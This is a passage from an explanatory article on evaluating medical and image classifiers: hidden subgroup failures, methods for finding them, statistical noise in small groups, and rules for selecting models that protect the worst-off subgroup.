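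Wrong costs are easier to correct than a wrong outcome. The validation data already contain the true and false positives, so a developer can cross-validate net benefit as easily as accuracy. It is harder to agree on a plausible range for *p*, which is for doctors and patients to decide. The formula also assumes that every ill person found benefits equally and that everyone the model flags can be treated. A programme with a fixed number of places has to compare models by how well they perform when each flags only that many people.

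The counts still come from the recorded outcome. If 50 of model B's 150 false alarms were ill people whom no doctor had diagnosed, its true net benefit would be 0.140 − 0.100/9 = 0.129 instead of 0.073.

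## How does an average score hide failure in a subgroup?

A model can predict the right outcome, with its errors sensibly priced, and still fail a group of people too small to move the average. Suppose a disease takes two forms. Nine tenths of patients have the common form, and a model detects 97% of them. The rest have a rare form, and the model detects 60% of them. Its sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, is

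$$0.9\times 97\%+0.1\times 60\%=93.3\%$$

The 93.3% average doesn't show that the model misses four in ten patients with the rare form. The average is below the common form's score by the rare form's share of patients times the gap between the two scores, here 0.1 × 37 = 3.7 points. If only 1% of patients had the rare form, the same gap would lower the average by 0.37 points.

As the earlier 90/10 split example showed, the model with the better average may be worse for the small group. A developer who knows which patients have which form can report both figures, or choose models by worst-group accuracy. But often nobody has recorded the form. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019): a class contains unlabelled subgroups on which the model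 performs very differently.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Their main example is a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. One of the 14 conditions it detects is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains so that the team could score cases with and without drains separately.

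They used the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. The model's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. (These reported figures do not combine by simple weighting, as the sensitivities above do.)

A patient with a drain already has a diagnosis and is receiving treatment, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The model was therefore weakest on the patients for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous. Drains appeared in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated. The fuller 2020 version, by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, also gives the model's sensitivity for each group at a threshold so lenient that half of the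 patients without the condition get a false alarm. The model still missed 15% of the cases without a drain at that threshold, compared with 1% of those with one.

Reliance on drains may not explain the whole gap. Small untreated collapses may also be harder to detect, since they are subtle enough that radiologists often miss them too.

A nearly perfect average score can also hide failure in a subgroup. A hip-fracture model from the Royal Adelaide Hospital had an AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 0.981 on 643 fractures. On the 38 fractures that a radiologist described as subtle, its sensitivity was 0.900. These made up 6% of the fractures but about four of the roughly twelve misses. They are also the fractures a human reader is most likely to want help with.

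### Why some groups fail

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name four causes: a group may be rare, its labels may be poor, its distinguishing features may be subtle, or it may lack a feature that usually accompanies the outcome, such as the drain. They tested the first two on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 20 broad classes, each divided into five finer ones. They trained a model on only the broad classes and measured its accuracy within each finer class. Accuracy in the worst finer class was sometimes more than 30 points below that of its broad class. When they shuffled the finer labels at random, the variance between groups fell by 66% on average, so chance alone does not explain the differences.

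Removing 75% of the dolphin pictures from the training data cut accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Giving a quarter of the mountain pictures a random wrong label cut accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, and on their broad class from 87% to 82%.

A subgroup's rarity alone is a poor guide to whether a model will fail on it. In MURA, a collection of bone X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", metal implants made up 11% of the abnormal cases and degenerative joint disease 43%. The model's AUC was 0.98 for the implants and 0.76 for the joint disease, compared with 0.91 overall. Metal is easy to see on an X-ray, while joint disease is subtler, and only 60% of such cases were originally labelled abnormal. This gap probably does little harm, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

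Not every model fails this way. A later model trained to recognise up to 124 findings on chest X-rays detected collapsed lungs about as well in several clinically important subgroups as it did overall.

### Labels, audits and clusters

These results came from three ways of looking for failing groups. In the first, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion, experts decide in advance which finer classes matter and label the test data with them. This exposed the failures on subtle hip fractures and degenerative joints. A profession can agree on a standard list of classes, but the method misses any group not on the list, and new treatments or diseases can make it outdated. Labelling is also expensive.

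In an error audit, a person looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern, which is how the radiologist found the drains without having listed them beforehand. An audit takes less work, but the auditor has to notice the pattern, and a rare group may contribute too few errors to stand out.

The third approach uses an algorithm to search for subgroups where the model fails. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used *k*-means, a standard clustering method, to group the images in each class by the similarity of the numbers the model computes just before its final prediction. They tried dividing each class into two to five clusters. For each number of clusters, they considered only clusters of more than 100 images and selected the two whose error rates differed most. From these pairs, they kept the one whose clusters were furthest apart. If a cluster with many errors contains an unusual mix of cases,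 a person can examine it and try to work out why.

| Class | Subgroup | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | With chest drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Carnivores (CIFAR-100) | Bears | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| Abnormal bone X-ray | Metal implant | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Abnormal bone X-ray | Degenerative disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

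Clustering worked well for drains, since the high-error cluster consisted mostly of patients without a drain. It failed on the bone X-rays, where the two clusters had almost the same make-up and both contained few of the degenerative cases on which the model did worst. An auditor who relied on the clusters would have had no reason to suspect that the model did poorly on joint disease.

### An automated search, step by step

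*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more elaborate search. For example, a classifier that looks for birds in photographs might also report them in empty skies, because most birds in its training data appear against the sky. Domino would look for the group of empty-sky photographs as follows.

1. **Embed.** A separate model, such as CLIP, converts each held-out image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. CLIP learned from images paired with text, so pictures with similar content get similar embeddings, and so do phrases that describe them.
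2. **Slice.** A statistical model sorts the images into groups whose members resemble each other in three respects: the embedding $z$, the true label $y$ and the classifier's prediction $\hat y$. Empty skies mistaken for birds share all three.
3. **Describe.** The method averages the embeddings in each group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches what is left.

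In the second step, the method chooses the groups $S_1,\dots,S_k$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

A high setting of $\gamma$ favours groups in which the classifier makes the same kind of error, while a low setting favours groups whose images look alike.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases, each with a known failing group, drawn from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but missed it in nearly two thirds. For photographs, the description it ranked first was the group's exact name or a synonym in about 35% of cases. The researchers warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

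The experiments also suggest why clustering worked on drains but not on joints. When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced the separate model's embeddings of photographs with the classifier's own internal features, the search became much less accurate, though accuracy fell far less where the failure came from a correlation. A classifier that relies on drains has to represent them internally, so its features will separate patients with and without them. If a classifier has never learned to recognise worn joints, its features may not distinguish them.

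A group of images is also of little use until someone works out what the images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 people to look at 40 groups of photographs and describe where an object-detection model was failing. The groups came from Domino and a similar method called PlaneSpot. For comparison, people described random samples of the model's errors. The team then tested each description on new photographs that matched it. People were right more often about the groups from the two methods than about the random samples.

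A description that fitted most of the pictures in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer. For example, a group of missed stop signs may consist mainly of snowy scenes even though the model does well on other stop signs in snow. Different people also drew different conclusions from the same group. A description is therefore a hypothesis that the developer has to check on fresh data.

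### Groups that no record describes

Three teams searched medical images in 2026 for failures that patient records would not reveal. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified version of Domino to a model that detects enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They searched without the true labels so a hospital could use the method on new, unlabelled images. To check the method, they first added two artificial marks to the images, and the search recovered all four combinations of the marks.

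On the real images, the search produced 15 groups, with accuracies from 0.61 to 0.92. For groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex, race and camera position, the range was 0.80 to 0.94. In one discovered group, which contained unusually many heavy men, the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. Other groups had no clear explanation. Two groups with many tubes and other devices in view had sensitivities of 0.39 and 0.15, and nothing in the records explained the difference.

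The range is wider partly because the method groups images in part by the model's own predictions. The model flagged almost every image in the least accurate group. Sensitivity there was 0.98 and specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared) was 0.02, as expected for any group selected for positive predictions. It was also the only group whose AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining images. The search did find a concentration of errors, but comparing its groups with age or sex groups is not quite fair, because age and sex groups are not defined by the model's predictions.

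In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped X-rays by how the image signal divides between coarse and fine detail, which can vary with the equipment and processing. They did not use the model's predictions or internal features to form the groups. They reasoned that training teaches a network to ignore such variation, so its features may not show the irregularities that cause it to fail. The AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of ill and healthy patients.

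The model's worst group for detecting fluid around the lungs had an AUC of 0.645 on images from a hospital not used in training, while every group defined by age, sex or camera position scored at least 0.824. The worst group was a pool of images with unusual signals, made by merging every cluster of fewer than ten images. On images from a Spanish dataset, the pool for the same condition scored slightly above average, so an unusual signal is a reason to check the model's performance but doesn't prove that it has failed.

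*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the missing attributes. Its method, CAPRA, predicts properties such as age band or image quality from the image and corrects these predictions using a small set of images with full records. A doctor can name the resulting groups. On eye photographs, the groups agreed with the recorded attribute most closely tied to failure for 83.3% of images, compared with 37.6% for clustering on the images alone. On chest X-rays, a rival method agreed more often (84.2%, against 70.5% for CAPRA). CAPRA has the same weakness as schema completion, which is that someone has to choose the attributes in advance. Li and colleagues also caution against treating its estimates as a patient's true attributes.

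### The cost of searching many groups

The more groups a developer examines, the more will look bad by chance. Five age bands, two sexes, five ethnic groups and four types of scanner combine to make 200 groups. If 10,000 test images are spread evenly among them, each contains 50. Even if the model's true error rate is 10% in every group, the worst-looking group will usually show an error rate of 22% or more, for the same reason that the best-scoring of twenty equally good models looks better than it is.

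Sensitivity is even harder to measure because it is calculated only from the ill patients. If a tenth of the patients are ill, each group contains five of them. A model that finds four of the five has a measured sensitivity of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 96%. Even for the 38 subtle hip fractures, the interval runs from about 76% to 96%.

The usual way to guard against chance findings is to set a stricter significance threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% false-positive rate by the number of tests, which here gives 0.025%. A group of 50 would then need at least 15 errors, a rate of 30%, to count as significantly worse than the 10% average. If the group's true error rate were 20%, the test would detect the difference only about 6% of the time, so finding no significant differences is weak evidence that every group is safe.

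*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, reduces the number of tests by comparing each group with a single complementary group instead of with every other group. Users can also set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes to combine. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which differences to test after looking at the results, because that hides how many comparisons the analyst made. Bissoto and colleagues dealt with a related problem by forming their groups on one set of images and measuring performance on another.

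Estimates for small groups can also draw on data from larger ones. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) replaces separate estimates with a regression model of performance across all the groups, and reports reliable estimates for some with fewer than 25 cases. This method assumes that performance varies between groups in a regular way. If the model being evaluated fails only on one unusual combination of attributes, the regression may smooth the failure away, so it is important to test how well the regression fits.

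### When differences between groups mislead

A statistically significant difference between groups may not mean that the model serves one group worse. Sutariya and Petersen trained a model to recognise malignant skin lesions and found significant differences in accuracy between groups of patients. These seemed to come mainly from how common malignant lesions were in each group, and no difference in AUC was significant. On chest X-rays, specificity for the label "no finding" differed between racial groups, but again the AUC did not. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but a single threshold produced different error rates. That can still harm patients, though the remedy may be to change the threshold rather than improve the model's ability to tell cases apart.

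Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even with unlimited, representative data, the best possible model will usually score differently on different groups, because social conditions affect health and so the groups contain different mixes of cases. Suppose that some people have a 10% risk of a disease, others have a 60% risk, and a model correctly identifies each person's risk. It predicts "healthy" for the low-risk people and is right 90% of the time, and it predicts "ill" for the high-risk people and is right 60% of the time. Its accuracy will therefore be lower in a group with a larger share of high-risk people.

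| | Share at 10% risk | Share at 60% risk | Accuracy of the best possible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 66% |

No model using the same information can close this gap by improving accuracy in group 2. A developer could close it by making the model worse for group 1, which would help nobody. Equal scores might therefore be a warning sign. A model with 66% accuracy in both groups would look fair but fall 18 points short of what was possible for group 1.

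Pfohl and colleagues recommend keeping the scores by group but adding a comparison that allows for the different mixes. The analyst chooses a variable *V* that might explain the gap and reweights the whole population until *V* is distributed as it is in group *a*. If *m* is the score for each person and $M_a$ is its average in the reweighted population, the remaining difference is

$$T_a=\mathbb{E}[m\mid A=a]-M_a$$

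Here *V* is risk. If the two groups are the same size, the whole population is half low-risk and half high-risk. Reweighting the population to group 2's mix gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. This equals group 2's accuracy, so $T_a$ is zero and the difference in mix explains the gap.

The right choice of *V* depends on why the groups differ. If the same inputs imply the same risk in both groups, the analyst should match on the inputs. If the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, the analyst should match on the outcome, provided the model does not use group membership. Otherwise, matching on the model's score at least tests whether a given score means the same risk in each group. Pfohl and colleagues therefore want analysts to state their causal assumptions. In US census data, they found that differences in the inputs explained much of the performance gap between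 racial and ethnic groups when predicting income, but generally not when predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

A zero difference does not prove that the model is good, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a poor model predicts "healthy" for everyone in the example. It is now right about only 40% of the high-risk people, which reduces accuracy to 80% in group 1 and 50% in group 2. Most of the damage falls on group 2, but reweighting again gives a difference of zero because the model is equally bad for high-risk people in both groups. Reweighting can't distinguish cases that are hard for any model from cases that this model handles badly.

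Scores by group may also miss errors caused by biased selection into the data. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people with a certain symptom, of whom 100 are ill. A hospital's records include everyone from group 1. From group 2 they include all 100 ill people but only 400 of the 900 healthy ones, because the other 500 never visited. The recorded risk is 10% in group 1 and 100/500 = 20% in group 2. A model that predicts these figures matches the rates in the held-out records for both groups, but its prediction for group 2 is twice the true risk. Comparing people with the same inputs or scores does not help, because the 500 healthy people are still missing. Correcting the estimate requires knowing, or assuming, how many healthy people from each group the records leave out.

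## Which selection rule protects the worst-off subgroup?

If the validation data have group labels, a developer can choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy, which is a model's lowest accuracy on any group. In the earlier 90/10 example, model A had error rates of 4% and 40% on the two groups, and model B had 7% and 15%. Their worst-group accuracies are 60% and 85%, so a developer using this rule picks B without knowing how common each group will be.

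Researchers usually define the groups by combining the class with another attribute. In Waterbirds, a standard test, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in images made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Landbirds on land make up 73% of the 4,795 training images, while only 56 images show a waterbird on land. A model can therefore do well in training by looking at the background. The link between bird and background is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not everywhere the model is used. A model that relies on it will often misclassify waterbirds on land.

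### The minimax objective

Let $R_g(f)$ be the expected loss of model *f* on group *g*, and let $q_g$ be that group's unknown share of the target population. The minimax objective is to find the model with the smallest loss under the least favourable mix of groups:

$$\min_f\;\max_{q}\;\sum_g q_g R_g(f)\;=\;\min_f\;\max_g\;R_g(f)$$

The two sides are equal because the loss on any mix is a weighted average of the group losses. It can't exceed the largest group loss, and it reaches that value when the population consists only of the worst group. Model B's error rate will therefore be at most 15% whatever the mix.

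The guarantee covers only the groups someone has named, and only if the cases within each group stay the same. The rule can also raise the overall error rate. If group 2 makes up 5% of the target population, A's error rate is 5.8% and B's is 7.4%, so a developer who is sure of that mix should choose A. The rule can also fail to separate models when one group is hard for all of them. If both models get 45% of cases wrong in a third group because its images are blurred, both have a worst-group accuracy of 55%, and the rule ranks them equally even though A is much worse on group 2.

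Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the same objective during training:

1. Compute the average loss of each group in a batch of training cases.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta\times\text{loss}}$ and rescale the weights so that they add up to one. The setting $\eta$ controls how quickly they change.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted sum of the losses, and repeat with the next batch.

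One training method gives more weight to the groups with the largest losses until the model improves on them. Discarding training cases until all groups are the same size is much simpler and often works as well or better, as *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) found on eight image datasets. Both methods need a group label for every training case.

### Hidden use of group labels

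Because group labels are expensive, several methods train without them. "Just train twice" is typical. It trains an ordinary model briefly, gives extra weight to the training cases that model gets wrong, and trains a second model on the reweighted data. But the developer still has to decide how long to train the first model and how much weight to add. A large weight tends to help rare groups and lower overall accuracy, so a developer who validates on overall accuracy will tend to choose a small one. The published results come from settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

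Methods often use group labels to select the final model, even when they train without them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that all the methods it compares do this. It applies the same selection rule to every method to make the comparison fair, but the scores don't show what a developer without group labels would get. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by their access to labels and separates those that use validation labels only for selection from those that also fit part of the model to them.

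Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains an ordinary network and then refits the last layer on balanced validation data. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) lists DFR's results with and without group labels in the validation set. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men, worst-group accuracy was 86.3% with the labels and 73.7% without. On the other five datasets, the labels changed it by about two percentage points or less.

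A developer who plans to refit the last layer should also refit it before comparing models. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, two versions of a model had worst-group accuracies of 78.9% and 69.0% before refitting. The last layer caused this gap, and after refitting replaced it, the accuracies were 90.3% and 90.6%.

### What each stopping rule costs

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the largest comparison of selection rules. They trained over 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and hospital notes. For each algorithm they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then repeated the best one with three random seeds.

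To compare stopping rules, they recorded each model's validation scores throughout training and noted where each rule would have stopped. They then measured worst-group accuracy on the test set at that point and compared it with that of an oracle, which uses the test results to stop at the best moment. Developers can't do this in practice, but the comparison shows how much accuracy each rule loses. None of the rules in the table uses group labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies in each class, and worst-class accuracy is the lowest of them.

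| Stop at the highest | Average loss, six main datasets | Average loss, all 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 points | 10.2 points |
| AUC | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 2.4 |

The figures for all 12 datasets come from the longer version of *Change is Hard*, where worst-class accuracy was the best of 14 selection rules on 10 of them. Stopping at the lowest calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) was the worst rule on average, with a loss of 17.9 points.

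Selecting models by overall accuracy reduced worst-group accuracy most on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The loss was 30.9 points, though it varied a great deal between models. About 90% of CheXpert cases belong to one class, so a model can be 90% accurate while getting every case in the other class wrong. Across the six main datasets, the loss tends to be larger when the classes are more unequal.

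| Dataset | Approximate class split | Loss with overall accuracy | Loss with worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 90/10 | 30.9 points | 0.4 points |
| MIMICNotes (hospital notes) | 90/10 | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 85/15 | 18.6 | 5.0 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 82/18 | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 60/40 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 57/43 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

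On MetaShift, where the classes are nearly equal in size, the choice of rule hardly matters. Much of worst-class accuracy's advantage therefore seems to come from detecting when a model performs poorly on a rare class. This requires only class labels, which every validation set already has.

### When class labels are enough

Worst-group accuracy can be no higher than worst-class accuracy when each group lies within a single class. A class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies, so at least one group in the worst class does no better than the class as a whole. A low worst-class accuracy is therefore enough to reject a model.

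A high one guarantees little unless every group makes up a good share of its class. If a group is a share *s* of its class, then

$$\text{group error}\;\le\;\frac{\text{class error}}{s}$$

because the group's errors can't outnumber those of the whole class. With a class error of 10%, a group that makes up half the class has an error rate of at most 20%. For a group that makes up 5% of the class, the limit is 200%, which rules out nothing.

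The rule fails when the model does badly on a small group within a class. Suppose a validation set contains 500 healthy people and 500 ill people, 25 of whom have a rare form of the disease.

| | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Common form (475) | 456 (96%) | 437 (92%) |
| Rare form (25) | 5 (20%) | 20 (80%) |
| All ill people (500) | 461 (92.2%) | 457 (91.4%) |
| Healthy people (500) | 475 (95%) | 475 (95%) |

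A has higher worst-class accuracy than B (92.2% to 91.4%), as well as higher balanced and overall accuracy, so selecting on any of the three would favor A. But A misses 20 of the 25 people with the rare form, while B misses five. A larger validation set with the same mix would lead to the same choice, and rebalancing the classes would not help because they are already equal in size.

In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, another rule beat worst-class accuracy on two datasets, both of which resemble this example. In CelebA, blond men are only about 6% of the blond class. CXRMultisite combines chest X-rays from two sources, with 90% of the pneumonia cases from one and 90% of the healthy cases from the other. A model can learn to recognise the source instead of the disease, and it will then fail on the 10% of each class that comes from the other source. On CXRMultisite, stopping by worst-class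 accuracy lost 6.9 points, only slightly less than the 8.2 points lost by using overall accuracy.

Waterbirds also has a strong spurious correlation, but worst-class accuracy lost only 0.8 points on it. In its validation set, unlike its training set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Each group therefore makes up half of its class, so its error rate can be at most twice the class's error rate. Building such a validation set required knowing about the backgrounds, so the rule benefits from group information even though it uses no group labels.

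### The cost in precision

A model can improve its worst-group accuracy by predicting the rare class more often, which also produces more false alarms. Yang and colleagues measured this with worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision for any class. A class's precision is the share of cases assigned to it that belong to it. On the datasets they show, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, with a strong and roughly linear relation between the two.

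In the earlier net-benefit example, model A flagged 60 of the 100 ill people and 20 of the 900 healthy ones, while model B flagged 90 and 150. Worst-class accuracy is 60% for A and 83% for B. But 75% of the people A flags are ill, compared with 37.5% of those B flags. B has the higher net benefit only for doctors who would act at a risk below 18.75%, whereas a developer selecting on worst-class accuracy would choose B regardless of that threshold. Selecting by the worst group or class does not determine how much a false alarm should count, so a developer still has to compare the leading candidates on net benefit or precision.

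*Change is Hard* counts calibration error as another trade-off because it, too, is negatively correlated with worst-group accuracy. This reading is doubtful. Lower calibration error is better, so a negative correlation would mean that better calibration and higher worst-group accuracy tend to occur together.

### Groups missing from the training data

Yang and colleagues found that better training methods did not help much with groups absent from the training data. Rebalancing the classes when fitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and by 11.9 points where the main problem was a rare class. It lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points on datasets whose test sets contained groups missing from training.

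A later method by To and colleagues keeps a trained network's features fixed and replaces its last layer with 15 classifiers, each trained on a different class-balanced sample of the validation data. A penalty discourages the classifiers from resembling each other, so that if one relies on a misleading feature, others may not. Without using group labels, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 35% to 50% on NICO++ (objects in different settings), from 48% to 54% on Living17 (animals of types not seen in training) and from 76.8% to 87.9% on ImageNetBG (objects on swapped backgrounds).

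Part of this improvement comes from longer training with more varied images, which raised an ordinary model to 86.4% on ImageNetBG. The 15 classifiers then added only 1.7 points. NICO++ removes certain combinations of object and setting from the training set but keeps them in the validation set, which To and colleagues use to train their classifiers, so those combinations were not entirely new to the model. The NICO++ score was also exactly 50.0% in every run, which suggests that the worst group contains very few test images.

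### Noise in the worst group

A group's measured accuracy varies by chance, and the variation is large when the group is small. With true accuracy *p* and *n* validation cases, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a subgroup's measured accuracy is 5.7 percentage points when the accuracy is 80% and the subgroup has 50 cases. Reducing it to two points would require 400 cases from that subgroup.

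The lowest measured accuracy across many groups is biased downward, as seen earlier with 200 groups. With 50 cases per group and a true accuracy of 80% in each, it averages about 74% with four groups, 70% with 16 and 66% with 64. Mussard and colleagues approximate the expected minimum of *G* groups as $\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2\log G}$, where $\mu$ is the true accuracy and $\sigma$ the standard error. This formula exaggerates the drop when there are few groups (it gives 71% for four), but it correctly shows that the expected minimum falls as the number of groups grows.

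If the bias were the same for every model, it would not affect the ranking. The random error does affect it, especially when the developer is choosing the best of many models. Suppose one group of 50 cases is clearly the hardest. Nineteen candidate models are 80% accurate on it, and a twentieth is 85% accurate. If the models make unrelated mistakes, the luckiest of the 19 will typically score about 90%, and the developer will pick the better model only about one time in five. Real models often fail on the same cases, which makes the comparison more reliable. But every setting and stopping point counts as a candidate, so a search can involve far more than twenty.

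*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports this problem on a dataset called Follicles. Validation scores predicted test performance unreliably even with the true group labels. When an automatic method produced the labels, selection was hardly better than picking a model at random. Group DRO and DFR suffered less because they have few settings to tune. This left fewer candidate models, and so less chance of finding one that happened to fit the few minority cases in the validation set while still relying on the spurious correlation.

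### Averaging the worst few groups

Mussard and colleagues propose a steadier rule, which averages the accuracies of the *M* worst groups. To test it, they redrew photographs of subjects such as birds, aeroplanes and plants in different visual styles, such as cloud or Chinese art. In the training data, each class had ten times as many images in one style as in each of the others. With eight classes and eight styles, there were 64 groups. They used three different rules to tune one method, which trains on equal numbers of images from each group, and then measured worst-group accuracy on the test set.

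| Dataset (64 groups) | Tuned on overall accuracy | Tuned on the worst group | Tuned on the three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial images | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Averaging the three worst groups gave the best result on five of the six datasets, although some differences are no larger than the uncertainty in the figures. With 16 groups, each rule gave the best result on two datasets.

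Tuning on the worst group did particularly badly with 64 groups, where it did worse than tuning on overall accuracy for four of the six datasets. Part of the reason is that an automatic search for good settings uses the scores of settings it has already tried to choose what to try next. If many of those settings score close to zero on the worst group, their scores provide little guidance.

Mussard and colleagues used validation sets in which the groups were balanced, which may explain why their results seem to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found overall accuracy to be one of the worst rules. With balanced groups, overall accuracy is close to adjusted accuracy, an average in which every group counts equally, and Yang and colleagues found that adjusted accuracy rises and falls with worst-group accuracy. In validation data with a 90/10 split, overall accuracy is a very different measure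 because the larger group gets 90% of the weight. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, prefer adjusted accuracy when calculating which groups to collect more data from, because worst-group accuracy changes abruptly when a different group becomes the worst.

Selecting settings by average loss over all cases is sometimes safer, even when the goal is to protect the worst-off group. In *Shaky Prepend*, Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) simulated a problem in which the settings that minimise overall loss differ from those that minimise the worst group's loss. With 26,000 training points, tuning on each measure gave the best result on that measure. With 260, tuning on the worst group's loss became unreliable, and one randomised method had a larger worst-group loss than when it was tuned on overall loss. They recommend tuning on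 the measure that matters when validation data are plentiful and on overall loss when they are scarce. Because the evidence comes from a simple simulation, it doesn't show how many cases a real application needs.

Training each candidate several times also reduces the noise. *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, ranks settings by worst-group accuracy but favours those whose results are stable across random seeds and whose average accuracy remains competitive. Repeated training shows how much results vary by chance between runs, but it doesn't remove the effect of chance in the validation cases, because every run uses the same ones.

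### Choosing a rule

The best-supported rule depends on how much data and group information the developer has. The boundaries in this table are rough because they depend on how many models the developer compares and how much those models differ.

| Validation data | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels, with several hundred cases in every group | Worst-group accuracy | May favour a model with many false alarms |
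| Group labels, but many groups or only a few dozen cases in some | Average of the few worst groups, or of all groups equally | One failing group can hide in the average |
| Group labels, but very few cases overall | Overall loss, with few candidate models | Gives little information about small groups |
| No group labels, and one class much rarer than the others | Worst-class accuracy | Misses a failing minority within a class |
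| No group labels, and classes of similar size | No reliable rule; search for failing groups first | The search may miss them |

Average validation accuracy may be enough to select a model that protects the worst-off subgroup if the validation set breaks the spurious correlation. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests a method that normally uses a group-labelled validation set both as a reference in training and to select models. On Waterbirds, a version with no group labels, selected by average validation accuracy, reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 90.9% for the normal version. The paper attributes this to a validation set that resembles the test set. Waterbirds is a favourable case because its validation images break the link between bird and background. The result may not carry over to a hospital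 that validates on a random part of its own records, because that sample will keep whatever spurious correlations the records contain.

Yang and colleagues likewise found that removing group labels from the validation set lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two points on average, as long as they selected models by worst-class accuracy. But the benefit of group labels can vary widely between datasets. With To and colleagues' better-trained network, using group labels to balance the validation data and tune the model raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on MetaShift and 5.7 on CelebA, but made no difference on Waterbirds and slightly lowered it on CheXpert. For a developer with a limited budget, labelling is most likely to be worthwhile where a small group within a class may depend on a different feature from the rest, as blond men do in CelebA.

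## Does a better score on familiar data mean a better score elsewhere?

Developers often have no data from the hospital, country or year in which a model will be used. They usually pick the model with the best in-distribution accuracy (accuracy on held-out source data) and hope that it also has the best out-of-distribution accuracy (accuracy on data from elsewhere). There is good evidence that this often works.

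### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from the same source as its training data and on a related dataset from elsewhere, then plotted one against the other. In most cases the points fell close to a single rising line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the second dataset that the line accounts for.

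| Source data | Outside data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
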